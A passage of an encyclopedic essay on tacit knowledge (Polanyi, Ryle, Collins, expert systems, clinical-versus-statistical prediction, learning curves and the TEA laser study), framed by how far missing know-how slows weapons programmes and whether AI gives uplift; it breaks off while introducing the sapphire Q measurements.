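# Tacit and opaque knowledge in dangerous technical fields

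## What tacit knowledge is

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that a person or group shows in what they can do but has not put into words, symbols or diagrams. Swimmers have it, and so does a laboratory technician who gets clean samples when a colleague following the same written method does not. Explicit knowledge is knowledge in words, symbols or files, which people can store and send without the author being present. Codification is turning tacit knowledge into explicit knowledge, for instance by watching a skilled worker and writing a manual.

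The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi brought the idea of tacit knowledge into the study of science in the middle of the twentieth century. Sociologists, economists, management scholars and people who study the spread of weapons took it up. Carrigan (2007), in *Learning to build the bomb*, judged that most of the explicit knowledge a nuclear weapons programme needs is available, and asked where states get the rest. She borrowed her definitions from the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, who define explicit knowledge as knowledge that can be passed on by impersonal means, such as a document or a computer file, and tacit knowledge as knowledge that cannot, or not effectively. They write that tacit knowledge "has not been (and perhaps cannot be)" put into explicit form, and much of the disagreement about how far it protects anyone is about whether it can be.

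### Polanyi and the bicycle

Polanyi opened his book *The Tacit Dimension* with the remark that "we can know more than we can tell". His usual example was riding a bicycle. He observed in *Tacit Knowing* (1962) that a cyclist can ride with no idea, or an entirely wrong idea, of how she keeps her balance.

Yet her riding fits a physical rule, which Polanyi wrote out in another essay. To correct a lean, the rider must steer towards the side she is falling to, along a curve whose radius is proportional to the square of her speed divided by the angle of the lean. Gravity pulls a leaning bicycle further over, with an effect proportional to the angle α when α is small. Riding along a curve of radius r at speed v throws the rider outwards with an acceleration of v²/r. The two effects cancel when v²/r = gα, where g is the acceleration due to gravity and α is in radians, and so r = v²/(gα). At five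 metres a second, a lean of six degrees calls for a curve with a radius of about 24 metres. At double the speed, the radius is nearly 100 metres. A tighter curve brings the bicycle upright.

No rider works this out on the road, and hearing it would not help a beginner, who has to get her arms and trunk to respond within a fraction of a second. On a bicycle with reversed steering, turning the handlebar left sends the wheel right. That rule is easy to state, but according to ACM Ubiquity's *Why We Don't Know Know-How*, an expert rider needed eight months of daily practice to ride one.

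The management scholar Stephen Gourlay thinks Polanyi had cycling completely wrong, but the evidence he cites in *Tacit knowledge* (2005) shows that people misdescribe how they start a turn, not that Polanyi's balance rule is false. The evidence is a 1988 study by Doyle, who looked at the marks that wet tyres leave on a dry surface. Most riders believe that they begin a turn by pointing the handlebar where they want to go, but the marks showed the front wheel turning briefly the other way first. This works because steering in one direction makes the bicycle lean in the opposite direction, as the University of Guelph's *Turning right to go left* (2023) explains. Polanyi's rule works for the same reason, since a rider who tips to the right and steers right throws the bicycle back to the left. A University of Cambridge explainer describes riders making such corrections all the time, in a wobble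 that is obvious in beginners and almost imperceptible in experts.

Gourlay's other objection, that nobody has evidence of riders following a hidden rule, is stronger. A formula can describe a rider's path without the rider using it, even unconsciously. *The stability of the bicycle*, in Physics Today, describes an experimental bicycle with reversed front forks that was very stable when pushed and released without a rider. The bicycle itself may therefore produce some of the balance that observers attribute to the rider's tacit knowledge.

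Polanyi himself explained why such knowledge is hard to put into words in terms of attention. A batsman watches the ball and relies on his feel for the bat, and if he looks at the bat, he spoils the stroke. Polanyi called awareness of the ball focal and awareness of the bat subsidiary, and held that nobody can be aware of the same thing in both ways at once. People can describe what they attend to, but they know what they rely on only through its contribution to the whole, and their performance falters when they shift their attention to it.

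Polanyi found the same structure in recognition. British police at the time assembled likenesses of suspects from a file of 550 facial features, but the composite picture could serve only as one clue among others. The atomic spy Klaus Fuchs hesitated over photographs of his suspected accomplice, Harry Gold, and recognised him only in a film of Gold walking about. Psychologists had found something similar in the laboratory when they flashed nonsense syllables at volunteers and followed certain syllables with an electric shock. The volunteers came to expect the shock when one of those syllables appeared, but named the wrong syllables when questioned. Although Polanyi conceded that such studies covered a narrow field, they establish that people can act on knowledge they cannot report.

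Tacit knowledge may still be put into words eventually, and Polanyi did not claim otherwise. He agreed that motion studies can identify some of the muscular acts in a skill. But he argued that the performer could already carry out those acts before anyone identified them, and that a learner who has mastered them separately still has to discover the knack of combining them. Similarly, he said that an instructor's words leave a gap which the pupil closes by her own effort, discovering something the instructor could not tell her.

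Polanyi had political reasons to promote the idea of tacit knowledge. He was alarmed by what Nazi Germany and Stalin's Soviet Union had done to scientific freedom, and in Britain, where he had settled, followers of the scientist J. D. Bernal wanted the state to plan research. In 1940 Polanyi and others founded a society to oppose such planning. Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, explains that the concept supported their case, because if science depends on knowledge too personal for any state to possess, then only practising scientists are fit to run it. The blog post *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026) discusses Polanyi alongside the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued in 1945 that buyers and sellers act on local understanding they often cannot put fully into words.

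Polanyi wanted a kind of knowledge that no ministry could seize, and it helped his case if that knowledge was permanently out of reach. The sociologist Harry Collins, quoted in Kiesling's *New Work on Tacit Knowledge*, thinks Polanyi made tacit knowledge seem more mysterious than it is in order to make room for the idea. Anyone who uses the concept to judge a weapons risk should not assume that every unwritten laboratory habit is impossible to write down.

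### Knowing how and knowing that

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle had drawn a related distinction in *The Concept of Mind* (1949), between knowing that something is the case and knowing how to do something. A person may know that a piano has 88 keys, and many other facts about pianos, without knowing how to play one. Ryle was arguing against what he called the "intellectualist legend", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* describes as the view that knowing how amounts to knowing that. On that view, a good cook's skill consists of knowing facts about cooking. One of his objections was that applying a fact well is itself something a person has to know how to do.

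According to Cath (2019), in *Knowing How*, the traditional position is that know-how is not any kind of knowledge of facts, and that it is instead an ability or a complex disposition to act. Philosophers left this largely unquestioned for a long time. In 2001 Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson revived intellectualism, the view that know-how is a kind of knowledge of facts, and Navarro (2021), in *Knowing how to*, traces the present debate to them. Roughly, Stanley and Williamson hold that knowing how to ride a bicycle is knowing, of some particular way of riding, that it is a way one can ride, and grasping this in a practical manner.

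Philosophers still disagree about whether skill is knowledge of facts, but the answer matters less here than one might expect. Even if the cyclist's skill is knowledge of a fact, that fact has the form "this is how to do it", and writing it down is of little use to a reader who has never felt what "this" refers to.

Ryle's distinction between knowing how and knowing that does not exactly match the distinction between tacit and explicit knowledge. Someone who knows how to solve an equation can often write out every step, so some know-how is explicit. And many plain facts are tacit only because nobody has mentioned them.

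### Collins's three kinds

In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), Collins complained that writers on the subject confuse knowledge that people have not told with knowledge that they cannot tell. He sorted tacit knowledge by what prevents people from telling it, and identified three kinds, relational, somatic and collective. He also called these weak, medium and strong, according to how hard each is to make explicit.

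Relational tacit knowledge is what people could write down but have not. A cook gives a friend her bread recipe and forgets to add that her oven runs hot, so the friend's loaf comes out pale. Sometimes people keep such knowledge secret deliberately, but often the omission is innocent, and an earlier paper by Collins (2001) lists some of the ways this happens. In a new and difficult experiment, many features might matter, and the expert and the learner have different ones in mind, so the expert does not realise what needs saying and the learner does not know what to ask. Or the expert does a step in a certain way without knowing that it matters, and a visitor picks up the habit without either of them noticing. With enough effort, people could make any single piece of relational knowledge explicit, though Collins adds that they could never do it for all of it at once.

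Somatic tacit knowledge is skill that resides in the body, the brain and the senses, such as balancing on a bicycle or touch-typing. A skilled typist slows down if she goes back to following the rules she learned by. Collins thinks much of this knowledge could in principle be written down, but that the limits of the human body prevent people from using the description. A robot with fast enough reactions might ride a bicycle by following Polanyi's formula, but a person cannot. Collins treats separately the abilities that depend on what the body is made of, which machines made of other materials will generally lack. In both cases, a human learner still has to practise, however complete the description.

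Collective tacit knowledge is what a person can learn only by taking part in a community. In Collins's revision of the bicycle example, which Kiesling quotes, balancing requires somatic knowledge, but riding safely in traffic requires understanding unspoken conventions between road users, which differ from city to city and change over time. Collins also gives the example of language, where speakers determine what counts as normal English collectively rather than individually, and each draws on that shared knowledge. He held that we know of no way to describe such knowledge or to build machines that possess or even mimic it.

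Driverless taxis now work in city traffic and language models write fluent prose, which undercuts the claim about mimicry. The claim about description has held up better, since nobody wrote out the conventions of English for those models. They learned from examples, and much of what they learned is opaque, meaning that people cannot yet extract it in a form they can check.

People often confuse the three kinds of tacit knowledge because, as Collins points out, learning almost anything new involves all of them, often at once, and they feel alike to the learner. A beginner whose experiment fails cannot easily tell whether her teacher left out a step, whether her hands are still clumsy, or whether she lacks the judgement that people in the field absorb from one another about what a normal result looks like. An outside analyst who hears that the technique "takes experience" cannot easily tell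 which kind is meant either.

The differences matter a great deal, though, to anyone counting on missing knowledge as a barrier. A learner who lacks relational knowledge can get it from one conversation with an insider, from an author who publishes the omitted details, or by finally asking the right question. Somatic knowledge can be gained through practice, or a machine can do the delicate part instead. Collective knowledge takes years to acquire among people who already have it, and a newcomer has to persuade them to let her in. Collins notes that a change in social arrangements can make relational knowledge explicit, but not somatic or collective knowledge.

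The philosopher Tim Thornton, in *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, objects that Collins keeps changing the subject from what a person knows to what a task involves. On Collins's account, a cyclist's knowledge becomes less tacit because a robot somewhere could ride by following a formula, even if she has never heard of the robot. Thornton calls this "action at a distance" and thinks it absurd as a description of her knowledge. The objection looks philosophically sound, but both the person and the task matter when judging barriers. Whether someone could succeed today depends on her own skill, and how long a lack of skill protects others depends on the task, because the skill is no longer needed once a machine can do the work.

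### When the instructions are public

Security analysts call knowledge or equipment dual-use if people can use it for both peaceful and harmful ends, as is true of most training in microbiology. A threat assessment is a judgement of who could do a given harm, how likely they are to succeed and how soon. Uplift is how much better a person performs with an AI system than with their other resources, such as books, search engines and colleagues. A correct answer from an AI system gives no uplift to someone who would have found it just as fast in a textbook.

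Much of the relevant science is published, and will stay published, because it is dual-use. Tacit knowledge is only one of the things that might still stop people from carrying out public instructions. Dennis lists money, materials, and institutions capable of managing a very large construction project among the things a state needs for a nuclear weapon.

In a 2025 paper, summarised in the post *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity*, Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey of the RAND Corporation urge analysts to stop presuming that making biological weapons requires tacit knowledge. They argue that what is called tacit knowledge consists of separate capabilities, and that an AI model might be able to put guidance on each of them into words. This follows partly from their definition, under which knowledge stops being tacit once somebody can express it. The argument is persuasive for relational knowledge,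 which someone could have put into words, but less so for somatic knowledge, because a learner can have all the guidance in words and still lack the physical skill. The post leaves open whether AI lowers the barrier or only makes the explicit parts of the work look deceptively easy.

Dennis, who writes about states and nuclear weapons, thinks that a lack of tacit knowledge probably won't stop a weapons programme, but is likely to make it fail more often in its early stages, cost more and take longer. In his view, governments can use the extra time to think and act. The length of the delay depends on the kind of knowledge the programme lacks. It may be days if one talkative insider could supply the knowledge, or years if staff have to train with people who already have the skill.

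## Why written rules do not capture expert skill

People who expect missing know-how to delay a weapons programme by years must believe that good instructions could not supply it. The philosophers Gilbert Ryle and Ludwig Wittgenstein gave arguments that seem to support this belief, and computer scientists tested it in the 1970s and 1980s by trying to write down experts' knowledge as rules for a machine. The philosophical arguments are sound, but they prove less than people often think.

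### The regress of rules

A recipe for sponge cake tells the cook to add flour to beaten eggs and "stir gently". A beginner doesn't know how gently, so the author adds a second rule, to stir slowly enough to keep the air in. The beginner then has to tell whether the mixture is losing air. The author adds that the mixture turns runny when it loses air, and the beginner has to judge what counts as runny. The author could specify twenty turns of the spoon a minute, but that may suit only one bowl and one quantity of batter, and using a rule to adjust the number would take judgement too. However many rules the author writes, the cook has to apply the last one without another rule to guide her.

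Wittgenstein made the point with arithmetic in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). He imagined a pupil who learns to write a series by adding two, does it correctly as far as 1000, and then writes 1004, 1008, 1012. The pupil believes he is going on in the same way. His teacher can explain the rule again, but the pupil may misread the explanation too, and any finite list of examples fits more than one rule. Wittgenstein concluded that there must be a way of grasping a rule that is not another interpretation of it. People show this grasp in what they do, and they acquire it through training in a shared practice.

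Ryle used a regress against the intellectualist legend. Considering a rule, he pointed out, is itself something people do well or badly. A cook can call to mind an irrelevant rule, or the right one too late. If every intelligent act needed an earlier intelligent act of considering, she would never pick up the spoon. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out one version of the argument with these premises:

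1. Whoever performs an action uses her knowledge of how to perform it.
2. Knowing how to perform an action consists in knowing some fact.
3. To use her knowledge of a fact, a person has to contemplate that fact.

When a cook stirs cake batter, she uses her knowledge of how to stir. If that knowledge is knowledge of a fact, and using it requires contemplating the fact, then she must contemplate the fact before she stirs. But contemplating is also an action, so she must know how to do that too, which requires contemplating a further fact, and so on without end. Nobody can contemplate infinitely many facts before stirring, so at least one premise is false. Ryle rejected the premise that know-how is knowledge of facts.

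Ryle's opponents reject the other premises of his regress argument. The philosopher Carl Ginet observed that people leaving a room turn the knob and push the door automatically, using their knowledge of how it opens without contemplating anything. The intellectualists Stanley and Williamson add that only intentional actions draw on know-how. A clumsy person can trip without the know-how of a clown who tumbles on purpose. If facts can come to mind without any intention to summon them, the regress stops after one step. Stanley later proposed that automatic mechanisms apply a person's knowledge to what she does. *Problems with Intellectualism*, a reply to him, argues that this cannot give an adequate account of skilled action. The cook's case suggests why. The small adjustments she makes as the batter thickens are a large part of her skill, and assigning them to a mechanism explains little.

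Ginet's door example is a good answer to the strict form of the regress, but it works because some knowledge guides action without further instruction, and a recipe cannot make its reader's knowledge work that way. Ryle adapted a story by Lewis Carroll to make a similar point about logic. A student understands the premises of an argument but does not see that the conclusion follows. His teacher adds another premise, that if the premises are true then so is the conclusion. The student accepts this too, but still does not see that the conclusion follows. More premises will not help him, because he lacks the ability to draw an inference. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gilbert Ryle*, Ryle denied that a practical activity counts as intelligent only because an inner act of grasping truths accompanies it. He did not deny that skilled people know facts or think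 about what they are doing.

Stanley and Williamson have to explain why people who know the relevant fact often still lack the skill. Suppose a swimming instructor points to someone in the pool and tells a learner that this is a way she could swim too. The learner now knows a true fact about how to swim, but she might drown if she jumped in. Defenders of their view answer that she knows the fact only by observation, and that to know how to swim she has to know it in a practical way. Critics find the phrase "in a practical way" obscure, or suspect that it just means having the ability.

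The philosopher Carlotta Pavese compares practical knowledge to a computer program, which breaks a task down into operations the machine can already perform. Similarly, someone who represents a task practically breaks it down into steps she can already carry out. Whether an instruction is complete therefore depends on what the reader can already do, so "stir gently" may be enough for a practiced cook but not for a beginner.

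### From novice to expert

The brothers Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, a philosopher and an applied mathematician at Berkeley, described five stages in how a learner's use of rules changes with experience. They set out the stages in a 1980 report for the United States Air Force and again in the book *Mind over Machine* (1986), with learning to drive as one example.

A novice follows rules about features she can identify without experience, such as changing into second gear when the speedometer reaches ten miles an hour. An advanced beginner has met enough real situations to notice things that nobody defined for her. She changes gear by the sound of the engine, which she learned from hearing examples. By the next stage, competence, she notices more than she can handle, so she chooses a goal and uses it to decide what matters. A competent driver leaving a motorway thinks about her speed, the road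 surface and the bend, and decides that she is going too fast. Because she chose the goal herself, she also begins to feel responsible for the result.

A proficient driver approaching a bend can see that she is going too fast without working it out, because the situation resembles others she has been in, but she still thinks about whether to brake or just ease off the accelerator. An expert eases off without deciding to. In the Dreyfuses' view, the expert is responding to the resemblance between this bend and thousands of earlier ones, and no longer uses the novice's rules, even quickly and unconsciously.

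The brothers relied heavily on how pilots, chess players, drivers and language learners described their own experience, which is weak evidence of how people think. They also reported some observations of what experts did. Air Force instructors taught trainees a fixed order for scanning the cockpit instruments and believed that they used it themselves, but psychologists who tracked the instructors' eyes in a simulator found no sign of that order or of any other rule. In another test, the chess master Julio Kaplan had to add up numbers read aloud to him about once a second while playing at five seconds a move. He still more than held his own against a slightly weaker master. One player's games prove little about experts in general, but they suggest that he did not calculate his moves the way he calculated the sums.

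Psychologists have better evidence for the claim about recognition. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein cite an estimate that chess masters recognise between 50,000 and 100,000 patterns at a glance. Klein had also studied fire crew commanders, expecting them to compare two possible plans. Usually they thought of only one, which came to them at once from experience. They imagined carrying it out, adjusted it if they foresaw a problem, and moved to another plan only if they could not fix the first. This fits the Dreyfus account of how experts see a situation, but it fits less well with the account's picture of experts who simply act, because the commanders checked their first idea even under pressure.

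Herbert Simon, a founder of artificial intelligence, also thought that intuition was recognition, and that a machine could do everything it involved. He disagreed with the Dreyfuses about whether a programmer could write down what the expert recognises.

### Expert systems

An expert system is a program that stores a specialist's knowledge as a large collection of if-then rules and draws conclusions from them. To build one, programmers who called themselves knowledge engineers interviewed a specialist about particular cases and turned the answers into rules. They then ran the program on new cases and showed the specialist its mistakes, and the specialist corrected a rule or added a new one.

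A group at Stanford University began developing MYCIN in 1972 to advise doctors on antibiotics for serious infections. The computer scientist Allen Newell, in his *Foreword* to a book about the project, called it the granddaddy of expert systems, though its own laboratory preferred to credit DENDRAL, an earlier program that identified chemical structures. A typical rule went roughly as follows: if the patient has a blood infection, the sample came from a normally sterile part of the body, and the bacteria probably entered through the gut, then there is suggestive evidence, of strength 0.7, that they belong to a certain group. Specialists estimated these strengths. When two rules supported the same conclusion with strengths a and b, the program combined them as a + b(1 − a), so 0.7 and 0.4 together gave 0.82.

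The Stanford group first tested MYCIN on blood infections. *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* explains that the results were encouraging but hard to interpret, because the study was not blinded and the specialists disagreed with one another about the best treatment. Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979), in *Antimicrobial Selection by a Computer*, therefore ran a blinded comparison on ten cases of meningitis. Eight outside specialists judged the drugs chosen by MYCIN and by nine human prescribers, without knowing who had chosen which. MYCIN received an acceptability rating of 65%. The five prescribers from Stanford's medical faculty scored between 42.5% and 62.5%.

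The evaluation covered only ten cases, and the evaluators judged the treatments without following patients to see who recovered. Even so, MYCIN's rules did as well as the specialists on this task, which counts against the Dreyfuses, who expected such programs to reach competence at best. But the rules covered only the reasoning from facts that a doctor typed in, after someone had examined the patient, taken the samples and decided what was worth reporting. Hospitals never adopted MYCIN for routine use.

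According to *Advanced Information Systems*, MYCIN worked well when its rules were complete and correct, but people found it difficult to set up the rules and to trace which ones had caused a wrong conclusion. The MYCIN group built a second program, TEIRESIAS, to explain MYCIN's decisions and help doctors amend the rules. They proposed measuring the rules' completeness partly by how many counterexamples still forced them to add or change a rule.

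Edward Feigenbaum, one of the leaders of the Stanford work, called acquiring knowledge the bottleneck of the whole field. Specialists would agree that a rule was true and then remark that anyone who saw enough cases would find that it wasn't, so the engineer kept running into new exceptions. The Dreyfuses thought this happened because an expert who has to state her rules goes back to those she learned as a beginner, having no others to report. In their view, a system built from those rules could only match a well-read novice. The rules also had to be maintained after the interviews. Digital Equipment Corporation used an expert system called XCON to work out which components each customer's computer needed. It was a commercial success, but it grew to thousands of rules and needed a permanent staff to revise them as the products changed.

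The Dreyfus explanation probably accounts for part of the bottleneck, though an engineer would still struggle with thousands of interacting rules even if experts could explain everything they knew. According to a column in Communications of the ACM, computers mastered chess and expert reasoning long before they could recognise a face, the reverse of the order in which children develop. People had explicit theories of the reasoning tasks but not of how they recognise faces. Programs became good at recognition when they learned from labelled examples instead of rules that someone had to state.

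### Knowledge that its owner cannot state

The philosopher of education Gary Fenstermacher objected that a person's inability to state what she knows does not show that nobody could represent her knowledge formally. For example, linguists can describe grammar rules that native speakers follow but could not list. The objection applies to much of this history.

A study of nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit supports him. The nurses could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before blood tests confirmed it, but at first they could not explain how. Researchers stopped asking for general rules and asked about particular incidents in detail. The interviews, which Kahneman and Klein describe, produced cues, some new to the medical literature and a few the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Nurses at another hospital confirmed the findings, and the researchers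 turned what had been tacit knowledge into a training programme for newcomers.

The psychologist Lewis Goldberg went further and dispensed with the interview. He asked 29 clinicians to judge from the results of a personality test whether patients were psychotic or neurotic, using cases from a set of 861 whose diagnoses others had made independently. For each clinician he then fitted an equation that predicted the clinician's judgements from the test's 11 scales:

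judgement = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b₁₁x₁₁

Each x is the patient's score on one scale, and each b is the weight that this clinician seemed to give it. When Goldberg tested the clinicians and the equations on new cases, almost every equation was more accurate than the clinician it modeled.

A copy of a clinician's judgement can be more accurate than the clinician because it removes random variation. Suppose that her judgement is the sum of a consistent policy and random variation, caused by tiredness or the previous patient, that is unrelated to the true diagnosis. The correlation between her judgements and the truth then equals the policy's correlation with the truth multiplied by the square root of the policy's share of the variance. If a quarter of the variance is random, her accuracy by this measure is √0.75, or about 87%, of what the policy alone would achieve. Goldberg's equations kept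 the policy and dropped the randomness. They must also have dropped any subtle insight that a weighted sum cannot express, but they were still more accurate than the clinicians, so losing that insight reduced accuracy less than consistency improved it.

### Formulas against experts

Goldberg derived his equations from the clinicians' judgments. The psychologist Paul Meehl had earlier asked whether a formula based on patients' outcomes could make predictions without clinicians. In 1954 he reviewed about 20 studies that compared the predictions of clinicians, mostly psychologists, with those of simple statistical formulas for outcomes such as academic success or violence. The formulas used only some of the information available to the clinicians but were more accurate in almost every study.

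In a later and much larger review, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000) combined 136 studies of human health and behaviour and found that formal methods were about 10% more accurate than clinicians on average. Depending on the analysis, the formal methods did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies. Kahneman and Klein report that the formal methods did better in 63 studies and the clinicians in 8, with no difference in the other 65. The formal methods were clearly better at tasks such as predicting suicide attempts and job turnover and detecting throat infections.

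These figures rule out any general claim that expert judgement contains something no formula can match, since in over nine-tenths of the studies the experts' experience gave them no advantage over a calculation. But the comparison covers only part of what "expertise" suggests. Grove and Meehl's *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* defines it as a contest between two ways of combining data about a person, and the data may include an interviewer's ratings. In *Meehl's contribution to clinical versus statistical prediction*, Grove and Lloyd consider the distinction between gathering data and combining them crucial to Meehl's work. For example, a formula can weigh a nurse's rating of a baby's colour more consistently than she can, but she still has to look at the baby to produce the rating.

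Meehl himself recognized that formulas can fail when something rare happens. A formula may correctly predict every week that a certain professor will go to the cinema, until the week he breaks his leg. Broken legs are too rare for the formula to include, but anyone who hears about this one knows to overrule the prediction. However, clinicians who are allowed to overrule a formula tend to see such exceptions too often.

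### When intuition deserves trust

Kahneman had spent his career studying errors of judgement and Klein had spent his studying skilled professionals. They wrote their article to find out where they disagreed, but they agreed on most points. They concluded that intuition deserves trust when the environment is regular enough to offer reliable cues and the person has had the chance to learn them through long practice with rapid, clear feedback.

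The fire commanders and the nurses meet both conditions. A burning building usually gives some sign before it collapses, and a commander soon finds out whether he read it correctly. Stock pickers do not meet them, because share prices already reflect any public information that would have helped. Feedback can also mislead. An early twentieth-century physician seemed able to sense which patients on his ward would develop typhoid, and he checked his hunches by feeling their tongues. His predictions came true because he was infecting the patients with his unwashed hands.

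Most of the comparisons of clinicians with formulas that Meehl and Grove's group reviewed involved weak cues and uncertain outcomes. Formulas do well in these conditions because they detect faint regularities and apply them consistently, though they are still often wrong. Kahneman and Klein know of no study in this tradition in which clinicians overlooked a strong cue that the formula used. Formulas also outperform people on tasks so predictable that people fail mainly through lapses of attention, as with the automatic trains at airports.

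The same professional can be an expert in one task and not in another. Auditors do well with figures such as unpaid invoices but may be much worse at spotting signs of fraud. A person's confidence does not show whether her judgment is skilled, because an unfounded hunch feels much like an expert one. A 1992 review by the psychologist James Shanteau found expertise among livestock judges, test pilots and astronomers, and poor performance among stockbrokers, clinical psychologists and intelligence analysts. Some intelligence analysts judge how close a foreign programme is to a weapon, and they may wait years to learn whether they were right, if they ever do.

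### What instructions still leave out

Experts leave out much of what they know when someone asks for their rules. This claim is well supported by evidence from the pilots and nurses, and from the engineers who had to build programs from such answers. But other people can often recover the missing knowledge by studying what experts do, if they have access to the experts. The stronger claim that no formal system can equal expert judgement is false.

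Kahneman and Klein list what a useful formula requires: the right variables, an outcome that people can measure reliably, a body of similar cases, enough benefit to justify the cost, and conditions stable enough that the formula will not become obsolete. Hospitals and banks have thousands of similar cases, but a laboratory attempting something unusual may have only a dozen, all different. An experienced person who notices that something looks wrong is harder to replace with a formula there. Her judgement deserves trust only if she has had prompt and accurate feedback, as a technician does when failed samples show up within days.

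A modest form of the regress argument also holds. Every instruction relies on something the reader can already do, but the argument doesn't establish how much. It may be as little as turning a doorknob or as much as ten years of practice. Whether a published method is complete therefore depends on who is reading it. Instructions that are enough for a trained technician may leave a newcomer unable to get past the first step.

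## How skill is learned by practice and passed between people

A newcomer who is stuck on the first step of a written method can try it, see what went wrong, change something and try again. Economists call this learning by doing. Its speed depends on how long each attempt takes, how soon and how clearly the result shows, and whether the learner can tell what to change. A darts player can throw a hundred darts in an hour and see where each one lands. A cheesemaker may wait months to taste a cheese, and if it is bitter, she has to guess which step caused it.

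Suppose a procedure has five settings that might matter, each with three possible values, for a total of 3⁵, or 243, combinations. A learner who tries one combination a day and sees no sign of progress until every setting is right could need eight months. If she can see each improvement separately, she can fix the settings one at a time in at most 15 runs. If a colleague tells her that three of the settings make no difference, she has only nine combinations to try, even without signs of partial progress.

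### The learning curve

In 1936 T. P. Wright, the director of engineering at the aircraft maker Curtiss-Wright, plotted the cost of building each successive aeroplane of a type. Mishina, in *Learning by New Experiences*, explains that the graphs looked like straight lines when drawn on logarithmic scales. For labour time, this means that the nth unit takes

Tₙ = T₁ × n^(−b)

where T₁ is the time for the first unit and b measures how quickly the time falls. Every doubling of n multiplies the time by the same fraction, 2^(−b). On what engineers call an 80% curve, that fraction is 0.8 and b is about 0.32. If the first unit takes 100 hours, the second takes 80, the fourth 64 and the eighth 51.2. Wright's own figure for airframes was close to this. Geanakoplos, in *Arrow's "Learning by Doing" and Complexity Economics*, gives it as b = 1/3, which makes a curve of about 79%.

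The gains shrink with each unit. On the 80% curve, the second unit takes 20 hours less than the first, but saving another 20 hours takes three more units. By the hundredth, each unit takes only about 0.3% less time than the one before.

In *The Economic Implications of Learning by Doing*, the economist Kenneth Arrow (1962) built a theory of growth on Wright's finding. He treated experience as a by-product of production, because people run into problems while making things and learn by solving them. Other economists at the time treated technical progress as something that happened as the years went by. One of Arrow's examples was the Horndal ironworks in Sweden, where output per hour of work rose by nearly 2% a year for 15 years without new investment. On this view, a group that has made nothing has no experience, however long it has owned the plans. Arrow also concluded from theories of learning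 that people need new problems to keep learning, because they gain less and less from repeating old ones.

A learning curve does not show who learned. Mishina studied this question at Boeing's Plant No. 2 in Seattle, which built the B-17 bomber during the Second World War. The first five aircraft of the mass-produced version, delivered in September 1941, took an average of 142,837 hours of direct labour each. By August 1944 the average was 15,316 hours. Labour hours per aircraft fell by 27.9% each time the number built doubled.

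Mishina concludes that the plant became more efficient because Boeing's managers had learned to run it better. Parts fitted more often without rework, and crews spent less time waiting for them. The average time an aircraft spent in the building fell from about a month and a half in late 1942 to half a month in 1944. Staff records make it unlikely that the gain came from more skilled workers. Many of the experienced craftsmen enlisted or became supervisors, and Boeing replaced them with anyone it could find. It employed fewer than 1,000 women in 1941 and 16,000 by early 1944, so the plant reached its best efficiency with people who had mostly done factory work for only a year or two. The bomber didn't become simpler to build either, since the air force kept asking for more armament.

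Mishina also found that the plant's highest monthly output to date predicted labour hours per aircraft better than the total number built, which fits Arrow's point about new problems. When Boeing cut production at the end of 1944, the hours rose to 21,357 per aircraft, although the total built was still growing. Mishina attributes the rise to the smaller scale of production, but the plant was also converting to another bomber, and skill can decay without use. These causes are hard to separate in a single factory. Even so, the case is good evidence that newcomers can do difficult work quickly if they join an organisation that already does it.

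### Learning from a working laboratory

A group that has only another group's published account is in a worse position than Boeing's recruits. Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, traced how such groups learned to build a new gas laser. A Canadian defence laboratory first operated the laser in 1968 and kept it secret until announcing it in 1970. The TEA ("transversely excited atmospheric") laser worked at ordinary air pressure, while earlier lasers of the kind had reached only about half that. The equipment was inexpensive, at between £500 and £2,000, and most of that was for items any laser laboratory would have. Someone who had built the simplest version before could build another in a few days.

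In the summer of 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories, two government and five university, that had built the laser or were trying to. He found them by asking at each laboratory who else was working on it. He then wrote to every physics department in the country and searched grant applications and citations, but found no others. Later he interviewed people at the five North American laboratories from which the technique had reached Britain.

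Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working TEA laser from written sources alone, though several had tried. The groups that succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or had exchanged staff with one. Often the first visit was not enough, and they went home, failed, and called again. Collins heard of two attempts to learn from an intermediary who had all the details but had never built the laser, and both failed.

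One reason was that authors held things back. A scientist at the Canadian laboratory told Collins that an article always contained enough to prove that its authors had succeeded, but never enough for anyone else to do the same. Often, though, the builders themselves did not know which details mattered. One group supplied equations for the shape of the laser's electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. One British laboratory could not machine them that precisely. Another filed its electrodes roughly to shape with templates, an American laboratory used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both of their lasers worked.

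In the Physics Today interview *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge*, Collins also said that people who had seen a working laser built a frame to hold a large, heavy capacitor, which stores electric charge, close to the top electrode. People with only a circuit diagram naturally put the capacitor on the bench, which made the wire to the electrode too long for the laser to work. A circuit diagram shows which parts are connected, but usually not how long the wires should be.

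The point about the wire was relational tacit knowledge, the kind that people can write down, since Collins can state it in a sentence. The study shows that the literature of 1971 was not enough, but leaves open whether a better document could have been. Collins did not rule out that a laboratory could succeed from print alone, or without print. The British defence laboratory and a French one were within six months of the Canadians in building a more advanced version, so good groups could work out much of the design for themselves. A later article gave scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers. An American laboratory that decided to follow it began by telephoning the authors to ask whether the tolerances were really correct.

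Collins also warned that his case was probably unusually favourable to his argument. The field was so new that physicists had learned little of the relevant skill in their training, and much of that skill could be seen in physical objects.

### The sapphire measurements

*Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) describes a measurement that Western laboratories failed to reproduce for about 20 years. The quality factor, or Q, of a material indicates how long it rings after being struck. Physicists planning gravitational-wave detectors wanted mirrors with a very high Q. A team at Moscow State University led by Vladimir Braginsky had reported values of up to 400 million for sapphire, but until the summer of 1999, nobody outside Moscow had measured more than about 50 million.

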